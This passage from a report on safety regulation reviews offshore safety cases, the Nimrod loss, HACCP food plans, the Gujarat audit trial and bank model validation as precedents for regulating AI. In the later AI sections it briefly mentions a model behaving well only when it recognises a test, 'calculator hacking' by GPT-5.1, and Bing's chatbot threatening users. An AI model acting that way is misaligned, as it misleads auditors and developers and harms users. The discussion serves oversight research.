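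The regulator's records of its specialists' challenges to the cases are better evidence of the scheme's effects. By the end of March 1995 the specialists had sent operators 588 formal notes raising serious concerns. About 40% of a sample of these notes concerned how the operator had looked for hazards or assessed risks. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks to the crew were tolerable, so it withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. One operator replaced six mooring lines, and another had to redo much of its hazard search. These changes followed from particular objections, so they were probably due to the scheme.

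Some managers also told the researchers that risk calculations had helped them find risks they had not known about. Others doubted the calculations, and many complained about paperwork. Among the workers, 72% said the requirement for an accepted case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. More than one in five thought the regulator wrote the cases. The researchers estimated that the regulations had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

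### Why the United States chose differently

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. A presidential commission recommended that the United States adopt something like the North Sea safety case. Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued against the recommendation.

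Steinzor's first objection was to the secrecy. In Britain, only the company, its consultants, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, a workers' representative could read a whole safety case. She wanted insurers, investors, public interest groups and government watchdogs to see the documents too. Her objection is serious when nobody has a complete list of hazards, because outsiders can notice what a company and its regulator have both missed. The engineers who exposed Volkswagen could test a car on public roads with a few instruments, but outsiders cannot test a platform's fire wall that way.

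Steinzor also thought the American regulator was far too small. It had 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities, and properly reviewing a document of several hundred pages takes several specialists. She saw little chance that Congress would pay for enough staff.

Her third objection was that the British system tolerates too much risk. She treats 1 in 1,000 as the level of protection the British rules provide, and finds it much laxer than American law. This is only partly fair, because the figure is a ceiling. An operator whose risks are well below it must still take any precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But the value placed on a life does determine how far below the ceiling the operator must bring its risks.

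BP had long been one of the largest operators in the North Sea, and Steinzor asks how a company with so much experience of safety cases could fail so badly in the Gulf. The Gulf had no safety case law, which a defender of safety cases could offer as an explanation. But in the 1995 survey, 15 of the 16 oil and gas companies said that the British regulations benefited their operations abroad. If those benefits do carry over, BP's failure in the Gulf is evidence against safety cases.

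Hopkins supports safety cases but agrees that they depend on institutions many countries lack. He thinks governments make a serious error when they pass a safety case law without creating a competent, independent and well-funded regulator. Its staff must be able to talk to company experts as equals, and need salaries to match. The British system also relies on the general duty. The nearest American equivalent covers hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious harm. Because a refinery has many layers of protection, losing one rarely makes a death likely, so the American duty usually does not apply. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, regulators told the company to bring its old relief valves up to an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice. Under the British duty, a court would have had to decide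 whether better valves were reasonably practicable.

The United States did not adopt safety cases. Its offshore regulator instead required companies to set up a Safety and Environmental Management System, following a standard written by the American Petroleum Institute. Companies have to analyse their hazards, much as in Britain, and pay outside auditors to check the system, which creates its own incentive problems. But they do not have to convince the regulator before they start work, so nobody with the power to refuse permission has to read the hazard analysis before drilling begins. Hopkins quotes the agency's director, James Watson: "We will do very few audits ourselves." Watson's reason was that companies would give less attention to their own safety if they could rely on the government to check it, and he may have been right about some of them.

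### The Nimrod's safety case

Nimrods, the Royal Air Force's maritime patrol aircraft, circled over Piper Alpha on the night of the fire to help coordinate the rescue (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. The crew received a fire warning within 90 seconds of finishing, and six minutes later the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board.

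The fire began beside a metal duct that carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay where fuel could collect. The duct could reach 400 °C. The crew could not get into the bay, which had no system for putting out a fire. Three changes by the manufacturer contributed to the danger: it fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

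The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. According to the summary of his 2009 report, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems, the successor to the company that built the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

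BAE Systems had listed the danger of fire from the duct as Hazard H73 but left it "Open" and "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had finished assessing it. About 40% of all hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of them.

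The project team then dealt with the open hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Its leader later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher, Army Technology reported. The team had little to support the grade. Fuel leaks dated back to the 1970s, but nobody was tracking whether they were becoming more common, according to *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of the full report. In November 2004, while the safety case was in progress, a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod.

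Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care would have prevented the loss. He called the work a paperwork exercise because the people doing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of Nimrod flights. On that assumption, the purpose of a safety case is to produce a document, and an unfinished assessment looks like missing paperwork. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base were the people who saw the leaks, but Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that they had no part in writing the case and that very few of them knew it existed.

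He found similar faults across military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents that gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. The documents described old aircraft as designed, with no allowance for wear. Auditors tended to check whether the consultants had followed the right process rather than whether the argument was sound.

Lord Cullen had already heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases during another inquiry, into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, whose results he published in 2001, five years before the Nimrod fire. A former railway inspector told him that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Offshore safety cases have also grown. Thompson and Taylor, who work for a consultancy in Aberdeen, report that the British offshore regulations expanded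 from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, and that a case may now run to 800 or 1,000 pages. It has to cover details such as the platform's lighting and lavatories. They still want to keep safety cases, but in a shorter form that the crew could use.

Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft were safe. The government also set up an independent regulator for military flying, the Military Aviation Authority. Its manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now includes the Nimrod case as an example of what to avoid.

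Hopkins considers it decisive that no outside regulator ever challenged the Nimrod safety case. The specialists who sent 588 notes to oil companies seem very unlikely to have accepted a document with 40% of its hazards still open. But independence is of little use if the auditor does not do the work. The Nimrod's independent adviser was supposed to provide this kind of challenge and did not read the reports.

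### Leveson's objection and Wilkinson's reply

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes her best-known criticism of safety cases, which is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and to overlook the rest. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so, and even if he is honest and hard-working, he may not look for the facts that would prove him wrong. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

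Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper, accepts that the bias is real but answers that the regulator's job is to attack the case. He helped to develop the British scheme in the 1990s and then designed Australia's offshore regulator, so he has a stake in the matter, but his argument is a good one. A capable opponent who reads the case can reduce the damage done by the writer's bias, but cannot eliminate it, because the opponent starts from the writer's account of the system.

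Leveson had also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source for this and that the published North Sea figures did not support it. He seems right that the claim was unsupported. But the figures he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regulations, so they cannot show what the regulations changed. He added that common injuries, such as falls, are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, and that explosions are too rare to give a useful rate.

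Gas and oil leaks are a better guide, since they are the first step towards a fire and happen often enough to count. Hazards, a British magazine on workplace safety, reported official figures from 2010 showing that serious leaks had risen from 61 to 85 in a year. The head of the regulator's offshore division said he was disappointed and concerned. If leaks occur independently, chance alone would produce a change this large, up or down, in about one year in twenty. The rise is worrying, but one year's figures cannot show whether safety cases work.

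In a 2014 message to a system safety mailing list, Leveson asked supporters of safety cases for scientific evidence that the approach was better than the alternatives. She pointed out that civil aviation, which relies on prescriptive rules, has one of the best accident records of any industry. But aviation regulators know a great deal about what to prescribe, because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft and investigators have studied their crashes for decades. Wilkinson makes a similar point about American nuclear submarines, which Leveson had held up as a model. They belong to one navy and a few classes, whereas even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. Coglianese and Lazer would expect prescription to work for aircraft and submarines but to work badly for platforms.

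### Searching for defeaters

One remedy for confirmation bias is to have the engineers who write a safety case also argue against it. Philosophers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes that engineers look for defeaters each time they add a level to the argument, before they add the next. They then address any they find by changing the system or adding evidence. Independent reviewers examine the case afterwards, and the engineers return to it when the system or its use changes.

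Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false. In the gas leak example, a maintenance record of a valve that jammed last winter would rebut the operator's claim that valves cut off the gas within 30 seconds. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim, but leaves open whether the claim is true. If the crew timed the valves with no gas in the pipe, the tests would not be good evidence that the valves close fast enough under pressure, although they might.

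The Nimrod team needed someone assigned to look for defeaters in its safety case. That person could have found two without special insight. The duct that burst in November 2004 was evidence against the view that such a fire was improbable, and nobody tracked leaks, which undercut whatever estimate the team had made.

The method is less helpful with hazards that nobody has thought of. Hawkins illustrates it with an insulin pump. The engineers' hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection, and the argument is that the pump is adequately safe because its makers have dealt with each credible hazard they identified. A critic can always object that the log may be incomplete, but this objection applies to every system and gives the engineers nothing specific to fix. They can only reply with evidence about who searched for hazards, what methods they used, and how long they continued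 before they stopped finding new ones. The Good–Turing estimate could supply some of that evidence where failures are common enough to sample, as they are for the AI models whose developers have begun to write safety cases, but platform fires are too rare.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals for expressing the strength of an argument as a single number, and found cases in which nine of them gave implausible results. One method takes a weighted average of the confidence in each part of an argument. In the gas leak example, it would give moderate confidence to a system with perfect valves and dead detectors, although the valves would never receive the signal to close. Most of the proposals rested on a worked example that happened to give a sensible result, and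 the researchers advised against relying on any of them without further validation.

The same criticism applies to Hawkins's method. He shows how it would apply to a simplified pump, but does not test whether engineers who use it find more problems than those who do not.

### Whether safety cases work

Some of the people who know safety cases best worry about the lack of evidence for them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, of the University of York, where much of the method was developed, write that there has been little serious research into whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort. The most thorough review they found relied on interviews with people who use safety cases and on published literature, very little of which was systematic. They regard accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully as little more than detailed anecdotes.

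Wilkinson disagrees with Leveson on other points, but he agrees that rigorous studies are scarce. He relies on a 2003 review for the British regulator, which found good support for the view that the regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. These findings are plausible and fit what managers said in 1995. But they come largely from people describing their own work, and a company that has spent a large sum on a safety case has reason to believe it helped.

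Habli and colleagues point out that most safety measures have the same gap in their evidence, and they do not conclude that safety cases fail. Companies keep their cases confidential, so researchers have few to study, and the systems differ too much for simple comparisons. Habli and colleagues would like to see studies that follow engineers at work and test rival explanations, including unfavourable ones in which a safety case takes money from something more useful. A controlled trial would be better still, but it would mean paying for two complete safety programmes on the same system, and they doubt that any company's senior managers would agree.

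## Management-based regulation: food safety plans and the auditors who check them

An American juice maker writes and follows its own safety plan, and keeps records for an inspector who may come only once every few years. It can start work without a regulator's approval, whereas an offshore operator in British waters must wait until the regulator accepts its safety case. Coglianese and Lazer used food safety as a case study of management-based regulation, and Coglianese and Crum now recommend the same approach for general-purpose AI.

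Researchers have tested this kind of rule more thoroughly than safety cases. One study compared about 31,000 American factories, and another was a randomised trial of auditors in India.

### A plan for apple juice

The food company Pillsbury developed the planning system, hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army to make food for astronauts. Pillsbury had found that testing the finished food would use up much of each batch before anyone could be confident that the rest was safe, so it decided to control the process instead. American regulators required HACCP for seafood (1995), meat (1996) and juice (2001).

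The juice rule was a response to an outbreak in October 1996, when unpasteurised apple juice from Odwalla, a Californian company, made dozens of people ill with *E. coli* O157:H7 and killed a young child. Juice makers had long relied on the fruit's acid to control dangerous bacteria.

Suppose a plant presses apples, heats the juice and bottles it. The managers begin the hazard analysis by going through every step from delivery to bottling and writing down what could make the juice harmful. Bacteria may arrive on apples that fell where cattle or deer had been, and mould in rotten apples produces a poison called patulin. The managers then decide which hazards are reasonably likely to occur if they do nothing.

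For each hazard, they choose a critical control point, which is a step where they can remove the hazard or reduce it to a safe level. Heating kills the bacteria but does not reliably destroy the poison patulin, so the control point for patulin is the earlier step where workers pick out the rotten apples.

Each control point needs a critical limit, usually a number that separates safe from unsafe. The American rule requires a treatment that cuts the number of the most resistant germs of concern by a factor of 100,000, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises that 71 °C for six seconds is enough. If the germs die at a steady rate, every 1.2 seconds of heating kills 90% of those still alive. A bottle that started with a million bacteria would have about 10 left after six seconds and about 70 after five.

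The rest of the plan covers daily work. For monitoring, an instrument records the temperature and flow of the juice, and a worker checks the chart. If the temperature drops to 69 °C, she takes corrective action: she sends the juice back for reheating, holds any bottles already filled and finds the cause. For verification, someone tests the thermometer against a more accurate one, and a trained employee reviews the records within a week. The firm also has to revisit its hazard analysis at least once a year and whenever it changes the process in a way that could affect the analysis. It keeps these records for the inspector.

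### What an inspector can learn from the plan

In a day, an inspector with the plan and the records can compare the plant's list of hazards with those known for apple juice, check the heating time against published research, and check the plant's thermometer against her own. She can also pick a day when the temperature dropped and ask what happened to the juice made then. If a whole year of records shows no problems, she should be suspicious, because equipment drifts over time.

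An auditor can't tell from the chart whether the worker made each hourly check or signed the whole column at the end of the shift. She also can't see a hazard that the managers left out of the food safety plan, unless she knows about it from somewhere else.

The juice rule requires firms to use experience, illness data and scientific reports to judge which hazards are likely, and the FDA publishes guides to the known hazards of juice and of each kind of seafood. A small juice maker therefore takes most of its hazards from a list that doctors and microbiologists have spent more than a century compiling, then works out where those hazards arise in its plant. HACCP seldom depends on a firm discovering a new hazard, so food is a less helpful precedent for AI than it first appears.

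The quality of a firm's planning is also difficult to judge. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) observes that "good management" is hard to recognise across very different firms. Some firms exploit this by doing the minimum and treating the plan as a formality.

Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the juice rule. But the rule combined planning with an outcome standard, the 100,000-fold requirement, and the heating used to meet that standard may explain more of the decline than the planning does.

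### Planning laws and toxic chemicals

American laws on toxic chemicals are a better test of planning alone. In the early 1990s, 14 states began to require factories to plan how to reduce their use of these chemicals. The laws let the factories choose their own targets and methods, and Massachusetts did not even require them to carry out their plans.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, before and after the laws. The comparison should remove the effect of anything that reduced pollution everywhere, such as a national rule or a cheaper filter, but not the effect of any other change in the 14 states at the same time.

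Factories under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable factories did, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* puts the reduction at 30%. This is a large effect, since the laws require a firm only to think about a problem and write down the results. The factories were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste.

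After the laws had been in force for six years, the two groups no longer differed. Factories elsewhere may have caught up, in which case the laws made improvements happen sooner than they would have anyway and kept some toxic pollution out of the air and water in the meantime. The planning may also have become routine paperwork. The published comparison is consistent with either explanation.

The data also have a weakness, because factories estimate and report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Some of the 30% could therefore be a change in reporting.

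Coglianese and Nash explain why planning alone might work. A factory might save money by reusing a solvent, but looking for such changes takes time, and a manager may reasonably expect the search to cost more than it saves. When the law makes her search anyway, she finds the change and adopts it because it saves money. This would also help explain why the effect faded, since a factory can find its cheap savings only once.

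If this explanation is right, the result does not carry over easily to rare disasters. A firm has a commercial reason to fix a wasteful process, but addressing a small chance of catastrophe may be expensive and delay a product, and the firm will not recoup the cost. Coglianese and Nash summarise a discussion in which many of the scholars and officials thought that the biggest environmental improvements need heavy investment, and doubted that planning rules alone would lead firms to make it.

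Studies of related schemes found weaker effects. Some large customers require their suppliers to adopt management systems. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing sites, those that had adopted a system under this pressure reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills, but no significant difference in other respects. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 and showed impressive reductions, but they had made many of these before the programme began. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese describe the gains from flexible rules as "marginal and at times only potential", and ask whether they justify using such rules more widely.

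### Jensen Farms

On 25 July 2011 an auditor spent about four hours at the packing shed of Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, and gave it 96 points out of 100, a "superior" rating. Six days later the first known victim of the farm's melons fell ill. The cantaloupes carried *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that is especially dangerous to old people, pregnant women and newborn babies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 147 cases in 28 states and 33 deaths.

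American law did not require a grower of whole melons to have a HACCP plan, and federal inspectors had never visited Jensen Farms. Supermarkets and distributors wanted some assurance about their suppliers, so they asked for private audits. Jensen Farms hired PrimusLabs, a California company, which subcontracted the audit to Bio Food Safety, a Texas company. The farm paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming.

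The farm had changed its washing system that year. The old system cooled the melons in recirculated, chlorinated water. According to a January 2012 report by congressional staff, an auditor had pointed out in 2010 that recirculated water could spread contamination. The owners replaced the system with second-hand equipment built for washing potatoes, which used fresh water with no disinfectant. The change addressed the auditor's concern but probably made the shed more dangerous.

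The 2011 auditor wrote on the first page of his report that the wash water contained no antimicrobial, but he took no points off for it. FDA guidance recommended disinfectant, but it was not binding, and the audit did not require the farm to follow it. The auditor also took no swabs to test for bacteria. When FDA investigators went to the shed in September, they found pools of water on the floor and equipment that was hard to clean, and 13 of their 39 swabs tested positive for listeria.

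Investigators had traced *Salmonella* outbreaks to cantaloupes before, but no known listeria outbreak. But people could see that dirty equipment and untreated water were a bad combination without foreseeing listeria in particular. The auditor had the relevant information, but his scoring system gave it no weight.

Doctors and public health laboratories found the outbreak. Colorado usually has about two listeria cases in August. At the end of August 2011 the state reported seven within days, and interviewers learned that the patients had eaten cantaloupe. The farm recalled its melons on 14 September, about two weeks after the state reported the cases and six weeks after people began falling ill.

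There is no good evidence that the auditor was dishonest. But a farm that pays for an audit wants a high score, and an auditor with a reputation for low scores will lose customers. An earlier case suggests that it matters whom the auditor works for. Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a *Salmonella* outbreak that killed nine people in 2008 and 2009, had a "superior" rating from an auditor it had paid. Nestlé, which stood to lose a great deal if the peanuts were contaminated, had sent its own auditors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006, and decided both times not to buy from it.

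### The Gujarat experiment

In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a randomised trial from the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how much the auditor's pay matters, which two anecdotes about American food cannot show.

Gujarat requires yearly audits of many factories with a high potential to pollute. Under the normal system, the factory chose and paid the auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. The economists worked with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the normal system and changed the rules for the rest.

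For the second group, the economists assigned auditors to factories at random. Each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Engineers from independent technical institutes then repeated some of the readings at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate also earned more.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust in smoke, but the economists' own measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as if someone had chosen them to show compliance.

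Under the new rules, someone other than the factory chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work. Auditors were then about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked in both groups, and they too reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from having better auditors.

The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement. If readings follow a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a factory in the middle of the comparison group cleaner than about 58% of that group. The improvement came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator could see their real figures. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

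The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool or the repeat visits. It also dealt with a hazard that was already known. The limits were numerical, and a second team could repeat the reading with another instrument. The new rules gave auditors a reason to report what they saw. That would have made less difference at Jensen Farms, where the auditor reported the missing disinfectant but still gave the farm 96 points.

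### Coglianese and Crum's proposal for AI

Coglianese and Crum base their proposal on the variety of AI models and uses, which they think is too great for a single detailed rule to cover. In their companion chapter, they compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife that can lengthen and reshape its own blades. A regulator could never list every safe use of such a knife, but she can require its manufacturer to study how people use it.

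They call this approach a leash rather than a guardrail. Unlike a guardrail, which keeps working once it is built, management-based regulation protects people only while someone keeps supervising the companies.

Under the proposal, a developer would document what its model is for, how people use it and how it might fail or cause harm. It would set procedures that its engineers would have to follow to find and reduce those risks. These might include red-teaming during training and a way for users to report problems. The developer would then act on what it learned, revise the plan and repeat the process. Regulators could read the documents and training information, have outsiders audit them, and order an emergency audit if they heard of a dangerous defect.

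The duties would vary with the danger. Coglianese and Crum would decide whether a system needs a plan by first asking whether the law would regulate a person doing the same task, and what the worst is that the AI could cause. A streaming service might lose some customers because of a model that recommends films, while a model that steers a delivery vehicle could kill someone. If developers knew that a certain kind of training made models leak sensitive information, the regulator could require more monitoring, more disclosure, or its own approval of the plan.

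Coglianese and Crum would keep some fixed rules. For example, a regulation could require a chatbot to give the number of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm himself. The juice rule has the same structure, with a fixed number for a well-known danger and a planning duty for the rest. Keeping fixed rules seems the most promising part of the proposal, because regulators don't have to trust the plan where they can check the result.

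### Compliance on paper

A developer could write an excellent plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Crum accept this, and warn that without continuing oversight firms may "go through the motions". Coglianese raised the same worry in an earlier essay, The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He acknowledged that the long-term evidence for management-based rules is less clear, and that even firms that start out seriously may let their assessments become "rote paperwork exercises". The fading effect of the planning laws is consistent with that worry.

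Coglianese and Crum answer that someone must audit the firms, and that the auditors need information about how a model was trained and how it operates. They also say the regulator needs money, good technical tools and talented staff from many fields, and must keep paying attention for years after the law has passed. It must be able to judge whether a firm manages its risks well, which takes more skill than checking that a document exists. Hopkins asked for much the same from offshore regulators, including salaries to match the industry's. Matching salaries would be expensive in AI. Coglianese and Crum mention that by 2023 companies were offering as much as $335,000 a year to people skilled at writing prompts.

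Their reply is right but incomplete, because it leaves the hardest choices to the regulator. They say that the auditors could be officials or third parties, but not who should choose or pay them. The Jensen Farms and Gujarat cases suggest that an audit can be nearly worthless if the law has the wrong party choose or pay the auditor.

A regulator could copy part of the Gujarat scheme by charging AI developers a fee, paying auditors from the pooled fees and assigning the auditors itself. Random assignment would work less well than it did in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories, because only a few companies train the most capable models and few outside groups have the skill to examine them. An auditor who hopes to work for one of those companies later, as a consultant or an employee, would still have a reason to be lenient.

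Repeat visits would also be harder to arrange, because nobody can measure the quality of a search for unknown failures the way an engineer measures soot. But a regulator could have two auditors examine the same model separately and then compare their findings. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one auditor finds 40 kinds of failure, the other finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 10, or 120. Together they have found 60, so about 60 more remain. The estimate assumes that the auditors work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Some failures will be hard for any auditor to find, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, two lists with little in common would clearly show that the search had not gone far enough, and a developer could not easily fake that comparison with paperwork.

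### Hazards the firm cannot find

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a firm cannot plan for a hazard it does not know about. With general-purpose AI, these unknown hazards are the main reason for wanting a different kind of regulation.

Coglianese and Crum reply that management-based regulation is valuable exactly when harms are hidden and ill-defined, and that it may often be the only practical option. It can make a firm define vague risks more clearly, look for a wide range of possible harms and take steps against those it finds. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona road. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of Uber's plans might have asked for more testing at night before the crash.

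That is possible, though it is easy to think of night-time testing after an accident at night. Even if other approaches would be worse, that is not evidence that this one works. If neither the regulator nor the firm can list the failures, a planning duty ensures that somebody looks for them but doesn't guarantee how many they will find.

How much management-based regulation can achieve depends on why a model goes wrong. Coglianese and Crum describe developers with harmful aims, well-meaning developers who train a model badly, and models that defy both their developer and the regulator. Requiring a plan should help most with bad training, because a well-meaning developer wants to know about its mistakes. A developer with harmful aims will write a misleading plan, so the regulator needs independent auditors. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the developer may report good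 results in good faith, and an auditor who relies on the developer's tests will be misled too.

Coglianese and Crum also concede that notable flaws in large language models have been discovered by users rather than by the firms that built or deployed them. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within about a week the company said that conversations of 15 or more questions could cause the chatbot to respond badly. Some users had received threats from it. Microsoft knew far more about the system than its users did, but there were many more users than testers, and they tried things the testers had not.

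Coglianese and Crum see this as a reason to give users a proper way to report problems. They also favor a mandatory central system for reporting incidents, so that firms and regulators could see whether a new complaint resembled an old one. An independent group already runs a voluntary public repository of AI incidents.

Food regulators rely on something similar. Colorado's doctors and laboratories traced the listeria to cantaloupes, although no auditor had marked the farm down for the risk. This worked because listeria makes people ill enough to see a doctor, and a laboratory can identify it. Many failures of AI models leave no such trace. For example, users who received the right answer had no reason to complain about GPT-5.1's calculator hacking.

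## Bank models from 2011: independent validation and its limits

Banks use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to, what an investment is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. From 2011, American supervisors expected each bank to have its models checked by people who had not built them and did not gain from the results. As with food safety plans, the firm looks for its own faults, but it can have much better evidence. A trading model makes a forecast every day, and the bank knows by the next evening how good it was.

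JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had this kind of evidence and a separate group of reviewers, but in January 2012 it still approved a model with a serious spreadsheet error. It then lost $6.2 billion on the investments whose risk the model measured.

### What the guidance covers

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). Earlier OCC advice had dealt mainly with validation, and the new guidance also covered how banks build, use and govern their models. The supervisors based this expansion on the experience of "the past several years", which included the 2008 financial crisis. They warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times, when recent data contain few large losses. Supervisors replaced the guidance in April 2026 with a version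 that excludes generative AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Under the 2011 guidance, a model is a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into a numerical estimate. The inputs can be expert opinion as long as the output is a number. The definition therefore covers a formula for the chance that a borrower will default, but not a loan officer's written opinion of the same borrower.

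Model risk is the harm that can follow when a bank bases a decision on a model that is wrong or misused. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict what share of its car loans will go unpaid. If a programmer accidentally left out every loan that customers repaid early, the model is wrong and its forecasts will be too high. A manager could also misuse an accurate model by applying its car loan forecasts to small business loans. Testing the model on more car loans could reveal the programmer's mistake, but not the manager's.

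Each bank also has to keep an inventory of the models it is using, is developing or has recently retired. A bank can complete this list even though nobody can list all the ways the models might fail. The inventory also helps the bank see where one mistake could affect several models, for example if ten of them use the same forecast of house prices.

The main principle is "effective challenge", which means that informed, objective people criticise a model and can get it changed. They need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to make the bank act.

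Supervisors examine whether a bank has a sound process for testing its models, and the bank's internal auditors are supposed to do the same. Supervisors don't re-test every model themselves, which would be a huge job. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said his bank had hundreds of models for one measure of trading risk alone, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The OCC did have to approve the models that determined how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses, but banks did not have to submit models they used only for internal limits.

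### The three parts of validation

Validators begin with conceptual soundness, which means checking whether the design makes sense and the evidence supports it. For the car loans, they would read the documentation and check whether the data include a recession. If the records cover only good years, the model was built without data from a time when many borrowers lost their jobs at once.

Monitoring continues after the bank starts using the model. Validators check that it still runs as intended and that the bank's products, customers and markets have not changed too much. If the bank starts offering seven-year loans but its data cover only five-year ones, someone has to decide whether the forecasts still apply. Validators can also compare the model's results with those of a different model.

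In outcomes analysis, validators compare forecasts with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank needs to find out why and probably rebuild the model. Under the guidance, banks should review every model at least once a year, including those bought from vendors.

Like an outcome-based standard, outcomes analysis can catch a failure that nobody has listed, because typing errors, missing data and changes in the economy can all make forecasts inaccurate. A review of a model's design depends much more on what the reviewers already know to look for.

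Under the guidance, when a model produces too few results to check, banks should pay more attention to its limitations and make sure senior managers know about them. A bank might add a safety margin to the estimate, restrict the model's use, or rely partly on another method. These precautions are sensible, but someone still has to guess how large the margin should be.

### A backtest with numbers

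Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its investments over a set period, at a stated level of confidence. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, or an average of 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. Supervisors call each such day an exception, and counting exceptions is one way to backtest the VaR model.

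If the model is accurate and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The chance of exactly two is 25.7%.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out how supervisors should respond to the number of exceptions. The committee, which brings together supervisors from many countries, divided the results into three zones. A bank calculated its capital requirement by multiplying a ten-day VaR by at least three, and too many exceptions raised the multiplier. The last three columns below show how often models of different quality would land in each zone. The 98% and 97% models are supposed to cover 99% of days but cover only 98% and 97%.

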